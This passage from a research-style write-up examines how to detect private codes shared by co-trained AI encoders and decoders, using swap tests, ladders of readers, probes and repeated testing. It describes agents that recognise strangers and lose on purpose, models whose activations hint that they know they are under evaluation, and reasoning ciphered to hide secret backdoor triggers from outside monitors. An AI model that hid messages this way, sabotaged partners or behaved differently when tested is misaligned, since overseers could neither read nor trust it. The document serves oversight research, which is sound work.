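A learned association can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when training one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With the same prompt, 50.4% of the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt, 12.9% did, which is close to the untrained model's 8.9%. A reconstructor might respond to a code only with its usual prompt, so every part of a competence check should use that prompt.

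### Agents that communicate about noise

Codes can also rely on features that many machine readers could detect but people ignore. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied a game in which a sender is given two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sends one of 100 symbols to tell a receiver which is the target. The agents receive each photograph as 4,096 numbers from VGG, a network trained to recognise objects, rather than as pixels.

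In one version of the game, both agents see the same two photographs. In the other, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should encourage the pair to communicate about general categories, such as beavers and bayonets. The agents learned both versions, scoring 100% on new photographs in the first and 83% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the numbers representing the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on identical photographs still scored 95%, and those trained on different photographs scored 87%. The noise contained no objects, so the agents could not have been naming any. When the researchers made the other noise vector the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The agents were probably comparing some low-level property of the two inputs and using the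 symbol to indicate which had more of it.

The agents' internal representations had also drifted away from the photographs' meaning. The researchers measured how similar each agent's representations were for every pair of photographs, then correlated these similarities between the agents and with those computed from the original VGG numbers. In successful runs of the version with identical photographs, the correlation was 0.98 between sender and receiver but only 0.33 between the agents and VGG. The agents' representations of two avocados with similar VGG numbers became dissimilar, while those of a cabin in a field and a telephone became nearly identical.

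*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) compares this kind of code to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from an image's raw content. Any decoder that computes the same fingerprint can read the message. Every agent in Bouchacourt and Baroni's game used VGG, so a decoder from another run might have learned to compare the same properties, though they didn't test this by swapping agents between runs. If it did, a swap test would show a small gap even though the code referred to nothing a person would recognise in the photographs.

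### Strings that work for several models

Image classifiers provide a related example. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain features that people do not see but that help predict the correct label. If two networks trained separately on the same images both learn such a feature, they share a way of reading images that people lack, without ever having exchanged a message.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) makes a similar claim about text. The researchers searched for strings that look unnatural to people but that language models treat as equivalent to normal instructions. They then replaced the instructions in a small training set with these strings and fine-tuned three models on it. Against models trained on the original instructions, the fine-tuned models had win rates of 49.8% for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B,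 where 50% means equal quality.

Llama and Gemma come from different companies, so this suggests that some strings can be useful to more than one model family. According to the paper, models ignore the irrelevant tokens, combine the relevant ones and infer the meaning from context. A patient person might be able to do some of this too. The win rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because only the instructions changed. If the models learned mainly from the replies, they could be equally good without understanding the strings.

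### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

If models from different companies respond to ambiguous text in the same way, using another company's model as the outsider will miss some codes. Their mistakes on ordinary questions provide a rough measure of this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

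| Set of models | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture agreed about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

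On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Whatever the reason, palmyra-x-v3 would be a poor choice of outside decoder for a code that text-unicorn can read.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree just by being right:

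$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models choose the same answer, and c_exp is that probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). So a model may rate a message as clear partly because it is similar to the encoder. A researcher could measure similarity with κ_p on ordinary questions to find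 an outside decoder that is competent but unlike the co-trained one.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, it will be harder to find independent machine readers that are good enough to use.

However, people may make the same mistakes that machines share, because some wrong options in a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others. To show that an error is specific to machines, a researcher would need human answers to the same questions.

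The amount of agreement also varies widely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But on the Helm questions, when two models both got a question wrong, their answers differed 40% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread evenly from about 23%, the level expected by chance, to 100%.

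Decoders that agree on a plausible wrong answer may still disagree about an arbitrary string. The listeners that Wang and colleagues trained on separate data agreed about captions but not about nonsense, and number sequences transfer preferences only weakly between separately trained models. A decoder from another model lineage should therefore expose many arbitrary codes, but it is less likely to expose codes based on associations that both models learned from similar text.

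### A ladder of readers

A researcher can measure how widely a code is shared by testing several readers, each less closely related to the original encoder and decoder than the last. Suppose four readers see descriptions from an autoencoder and must each choose which of four similar passages the target model was processing. Random guessing would score 0.25.

The machine readers rebuild the activation and choose the passage with the closest one. Besides the co-trained reconstructor, there is a same-lineage reconstructor, which starts from a fresh copy of the base model and learns from the same summaries. An other-lineage reconstructor starts from another company's model and learns to produce the target model's activations from descriptions that people wrote. The last reader is a person. To check their competence, the researcher also gives all four readers human-written descriptions in the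 same format. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Reader | Verbalizer's descriptions | Human descriptions | Shortfall | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | |
| Same lineage | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Other lineage | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Person | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.28 |

The shortfall is how much worse each reader does with the verbalizer's descriptions than with human ones. Its increase from one row to the next corrects for differences in reading skill. By that measure, about 0.03 of the score is private to the pair, 0.20 to the lineage, and 0.28 is available to both lineages but not to people.

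An ordinary swap with the same-lineage reader would have shown a gap of 0.04, and the researcher might have concluded that the descriptions were public. But the corrected gap between the co-trained reconstructor and a person is 0.51, and the same-lineage reader accounts for only 6% of it.

Without the competence scores, the last two increases would be 0.25 for the lineage and 0.21 for machines in general, reversing which is larger. The other-lineage reader scores low partly because it is a slightly worse reader, while the person reads human descriptions better than any of the machines.

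Subtracting scores assumes that reading skill and knowledge of the code contribute additively to a reader's score. The researcher can also divide each reader's above-chance score on the verbalizer's descriptions by its above-chance score on human ones. The three differences are then about 4, 32 and 35 percentage points, ranked in the same order as with subtraction.

The 0.03 for the pair may not be distinguishable from zero. With 1,000 descriptions from the verbalizer and 1,000 from people, its standard error would be about 0.017 if the readers' errors were independent. Since the readers see the same descriptions, they will probably make some of the same errors, so a paired analysis should be more precise.

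The averages also don't show whether each reader understands everything that the reader below it does. If a person chooses correctly on some descriptions that the other-lineage reconstructor gets wrong, the averages understate how much information each of them misses. The researcher can check this by comparing their answers on each description.

### When every model has similar training data

The ladder can't fully separate what is specific to a lineage from what is common to machines in general. If two companies train on much of the same web text, or on text written by each other's models, their models may learn the same odd association. The ladder would then classify it as common to machines, although a model trained on other data might not have it. In the example, the 0.20 for the lineage would be too low and the 0.28 for machines too high.

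Some evidence suggests that shared data matters. In the OLMo-1B models that Tang and colleagues tested, students that scored above every control had a median gain of 9.6 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. The median gain was 3.4 points when they shared only the training corpus, 2.1 when they shared only starting weights, and 2.5 when they shared neither. The differences among the last three are small, but they give no reason to think that new starting weights make a model more independent than a new corpus does.

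Adding more models with similar training doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it with a shared mistake. Similarly, even if most models agree on a code's meaning, people may not be able to understand it.

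Researchers can study shared codes in small models, which they can afford to train on separate corpora. For a large model, every other model that could serve as a reader may share some of its training data. The human reader's score still shows whether people can understand the descriptions, but the ladder of readers can't fully explain why people fail to understand them.

Researchers can also check a message against the facts, which doesn't require an independent reader. If a description says "mirror" when the story has a compass, the claim is false however many models can decode it. Dingeto tested this with linear probes that read the object directly from the activation, without using the description. In the story experiments, the probes flagged 27 of 733 false claims about things that came before the activation, and all 27 flags were correct. They missed the others mostly because the answer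 wasn't clear enough in the activation.

Probes can help even if every available decoder understands the code, but only when the code makes the description false. In a Pythia-160M model trained to keep certain words easy to decode, probes caught 93% of the false claims about those words, and 87% of the claims they flagged were false.

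## Which other private codes pass a swap test?

A swap test can miss a private code even when the outside decoder is competent and has nothing in common with the pair. The test question may not depend on the coded information, or the code may affect so few messages that it barely changes the average. The encoder may also behave differently with unfamiliar decoders, the intended reader may be unavailable, or the code may develop after the test.

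### Seven public bits and three private ones

Suppose a key is on one of eight shelves in one of 128 rooms. That makes 1,024 possible places, so a complete message needs ten bits, seven for the room and three for the shelf. The encoder names the room in plain English and indicates the shelf by choosing one of eight ways to word the sentence. The co-trained decoder has learned what each wording means, while an outsider has to guess the shelf:

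| Question | Co-trained decoder | Outsider | Swap gap | Information the outsider misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which room? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 of 7 bits |
| Which shelf? | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3 of 3 bits |
| Which room and shelf? | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3 of 10 bits |

If the researcher asks only for the room, there is no gap, and testing more messages won't produce one. The last row shows that the scoring rule matters too. The outsider gets the full answer right one time in eight, so the message looks almost entirely private, even though the outsider understands seven-tenths of it.

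The remedy is to test the outsider on everything that the co-trained decoder recovers. In this game the training reward is a good guide to what to test, because training would not have pushed the pair to encode the shelf unless the reward depended on it. The reward for a natural-language autoencoder depends on the whole activation, so a swap scored on the fraction of variance explained (FVE) covers more than one scored on a single question, such as the writer's native language. But FVE gives little weight to a fact that accounts for little of the variance, even if that fact matters a great deal to an auditor.

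Descriptions of activations can contain a lot of information. Denamganaï cites a result by Chalnev, whose autoencoder's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. By Fano's inequality, that requires at least 9.3 bits per description. The result doesn't show how many of those bits are in the public meaning of the words. Chalnev took it mostly as confirmation that the cycle from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good, and simple linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong, so an outside decoder should have to state specific facts as well as pick the right activation.

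It's harder to know what to ask without a list of what the co-trained decoder recovers. A technique that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for another purpose might help. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the description of its activation suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

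A researcher could instead give both reconstructors the same description and subtract the outsider's vector from the co-trained reconstructor's. The two reconstructors also differ in ways unrelated to the message, so the researcher should then subtract their average difference on human-written descriptions. If adding the result to the model's activation made the model mention a date that the description leaves out, dates would be a good subject for the next swap test.

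### A code confined to one topic

Now suppose the pair has a private code only for chemistry, which comes up in 2% of descriptions. Each decoder reads a description and chooses among four passages, so guessing would score 0.25:

| Topic | Share of descriptions | Co-trained decoder | Outsider | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Everything else | 98% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
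| All | 100% | 0.90 | 0.867 | 0.033 |

The overall gap is the average of the gaps for each topic, weighted by how common the topic is:

$$G = \sum_k w_k\,g_k.$$

The chemistry code adds only 0.013 to it. With 1,000 descriptions, the standard error would be about 0.01 if only one decoder is right on a tenth of them, so the code would be easy to miss. The code is much easier to detect in the 20 chemistry descriptions alone, where the outsider would get about five right, compared with about 18 if there were no code.

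The gap can even be negative. If the outsider decodes everything else slightly better, scoring 0.92, its overall score is 0.907, higher than the co-trained decoder's. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the outsider could decode the messages well.

To catch such a code, the researcher has to score each topic separately, which risks false alarms. With 50 topics and a 5% significance level, two or three will look suspicious by chance, so any suspicious topic needs a second test on new messages. Those messages should come from different documents, because twenty descriptions from one chemistry article are closer to one independent observation than to twenty. Dingeto found a similar problem in a control that should have scored at chance but reached 0.163, because it compared neighbouring activations that often came from the same document and encoded the same facts.

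A code can also be confined to one kind of claim, in which case it may barely affect the overall score of a description with dozens of claims. Flipping every claim requires another model to write the edits. Dingeto also tried a method that takes less compute, covering a claim's words with neutral filler and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. This needs only one extra pass through the reconstructor per claim, and its results matched those of the flips almost perfectly on which claims were grounded (an AUC of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). A researcher could do this with both the co-trained reconstructor and an outside one. If covering a claim worsens only the co-trained reconstructor's output, the claim may be part of a code.

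If researchers don't think of the right topic or kind of claim in advance, they can rank the messages by how much better the co-trained decoder does than the swapped-in one, then look for what the messages with the largest gaps have in common. This only works if the test set contains the relevant inputs. Bazzani and Mossing trained their baseline autoencoder on activations from web text, but one of their audits used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. A swap test on web text might be a poor measure of how readable the descriptions of those essays are.

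### Agents that recognise strangers

In a conversation, an agent can discover something about its partner and change its behaviour. Two studies from 2023 show how readily agents learn to do this when training rewards it. To produce agents with different styles of play, both studies trained new agents to do well with themselves but badly with an existing agent.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of this training as a baseline. An agent played three-quarters of its games with itself for the normal reward and the rest with a fixed partner for the inverted reward. Agents trained against each of four fixed partners averaged 23.8 to 23.9 points out of 25 with themselves and at most 0.01 with the fixed partner.

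Incompatible conventions could have produced those low scores, so Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that it could tell from its hints was unplayable. The baseline agents did this 1.1 to 2.4 times per game with their fixed partners and about 1.6 times per game with agents they hadn't trained against. They scored under 2 points in most pairings with other agents, although three of the 22 pairings reached 8 to 10. Cui and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to recognize when their partner wasn't a copy of themselves and then lost on purpose.

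*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls the recognition signal a handshake. In a cooking game, one player might put a plate in an odd place at the start. A partner with the same training picks it up but a stranger leaves it there, so the players can tell them apart as early as the second time step. In a simpler game, two players stand on a line of five positions and score by moving to the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. After training of this kind, a player stepped off in 16% of games with the earlier agent. The new agents also scored only 1.62 out of 2 with themselves, partly because they made poor moves to establish the handshake.

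Both studies found ways to prevent this during training. Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, picks the partner at random for each move, reinterprets the earlier moves as if that kind of partner had made them, and resamples the hidden cards to fit. The agent sees the same history with either kind of partner, so it can't tell when the reward is inverted. ADVERSITY agents played cards they knew to be unplayable at most 0.1 times per game. One of them scored 2.2 with the partner it had trained against but about 20 with two others, which looks like a real difference in conventions. Sarkar and colleagues start some training games with a mixture of moves from both kinds of partner, then switch to self-play without signaling the change. With a suitable weight on these games, no agent stepped off the line and the self-play score rose to 2.

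In a swap test, sabotage would create a large gap between agents that might understand each other perfectly well. To hide a private code, an agent would instead have to speak plainly to strangers and use the code only with its partner. Neither study tested this, but training could encourage it without an inverted reward. An agent that trains partly with people and partly with a model that learns alongside it may do best by using ordinary English with the people and a more efficient code with the model.

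Language-model agents may be less prone to failing with unfamiliar partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini in Hanabi teams with one to four copies of o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it covers only two models. "Self-play" here also means only that all the players are the same model, not that they trained together, so they may have had no private convention for the swap to break.

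Recording one-way messages before the swap removes the problem. The encoder gets no reply and writes each message before the researcher chooses a decoder, so the message can't depend on who reads it. Natural-language autoencoders already work this way, because the verbalizer receives only an activation and a fixed prompt. For a conversation, the researcher can record the co-trained pair and show the outsider the transcript with the final answer removed. The outsider may score lower because it can't ask its own questions, so the competence check should use recorded conversations between people.

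An encoder could still behave differently if its input revealed that the encoder was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned suspected evaluation more often for evaluation transcripts than for real use. The activations seem to contain clues that a verbalizer could, in principle, respond to, so it's safer to collect at least some of the messages from ordinary use.

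### When the intended reader is missing

To calculate a swap gap, a researcher needs the intended reader's score. But the researcher may have only the messages, for example if the reader belongs to another company. The researcher then can't tell from an outsider's low score whether the messages are private or just vague.

If the encoder is a language model that can also read, it can sometimes stand in for the missing reader. Anwar and colleagues took this approach with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning it on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher. The reasoning dealt with programming problems whose solutions also had to contain a backdoor triggered by a secret input. They then asked the fine-tuned model and several outsiders to recover the secret input from the reasoning, leaving out cases where it appeared in plain text. The fine-tuned model's advantage over every outsider grew with the number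 of training examples, and it was smaller against outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than against those based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may partly understand the cipher, or that the newer models may have stricter guardrails.

This works only if the encoder can also decode its own code. A verbalizer may not be able to recover its input from the text it produced, so it could be a poor substitute for a missing reconstructor.

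Another option is to train a fresh reader on messages paired with their true states. If it does better than the frozen outsider on new messages, the messages contain information the outsider missed, but if it does no better, that proves little.

Anwar and colleagues describe a related method that Anthropic has used on model reasoning. One copy of the base model trains on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrase of it. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, the wording may have carried hidden information. This method has the same weaknesses as the rewrite tests of natural-language autoencoders. Anwar and colleagues also point out that the base model may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples.

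In principle, a sender and reader who share a secret can hide messages in text that looks ordinary to every outside reader. A test that finds nothing without the intended reader is therefore only weak evidence that a message is harmless. Anwar and colleagues argue that when the intended reader is available, the hidden content can still show up in what that reader does after receiving the message.

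### Testing again as training continues

A swap test result applies only to the version of the encoder that was tested. If the encoder and decoder keep training together, they can later develop a private code that the earlier test could not have detected.

It makes sense to test more often early in training, because FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. In a run of 500 steps, the length of Bazzani and Mossing's baseline, a researcher could test before joint training, after 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, and again at the end.

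Even this schedule leaves long intervals between tests. Bazzani and Mossing used batches of 256 and sampled eight descriptions for each activation. If a batch means 256 activations, the verbalizer gets feedback on about 410,000 descriptions between steps 200 and 400, which gives a convention plenty of opportunity to develop. If the gap at step 400 is larger than expected, the researcher can narrow the interval by testing checkpoints saved between those steps. Changes to the reward, the KL penalty or the training data also justify an extra test.

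With seven independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. The trend is more useful than any single result, particularly if every test uses the same states and the same development decoder. If people will use an intermediate checkpoint to interpret a model, that checkpoint needs its own test with a reserve decoder.

The target model may also be changing. In Dingeto's preprint, the accuracy of probes fitted to a small model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations, but the model now represented it differently. An outside reconstructor could become outdated in the same way. If the co-trained reconstructor kept learning while the outside one stayed frozen, a gap would appear between them even if every description were plain English.

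Dingeto also found that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector), fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations from the two versions of the model, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. The same kind of map could convert an outside reconstructor's output to the new version's representation. The researcher would fit it on activations alone, so the outsider would still have no training on the verbalizer's messages.

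Small model updates may not require retraining the autoencoder. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders trained for one model work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss in reconstruction quality, measured by FVE. A new swap test is still worthwhile, because a private code could carry over to the new version just as well as plain English.

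Safeguards trained into the target model can fade too. Training a model to keep certain facts easy to decode prevented private codes in Dingeto's stories. When Dingeto stopped that extra training in one Pythia-160M run and continued with ordinary language modelling, about three-quarters of the improvement in fresh probes' ability to detect the chosen words had disappeared by the first check, at 250 steps. Applying the extra training at every tenth step preserved much more of the improvement. Dingeto didn't test whether codes return as the facts become harder to decode, but an autoencoder trained on the later model would need its own swap test.
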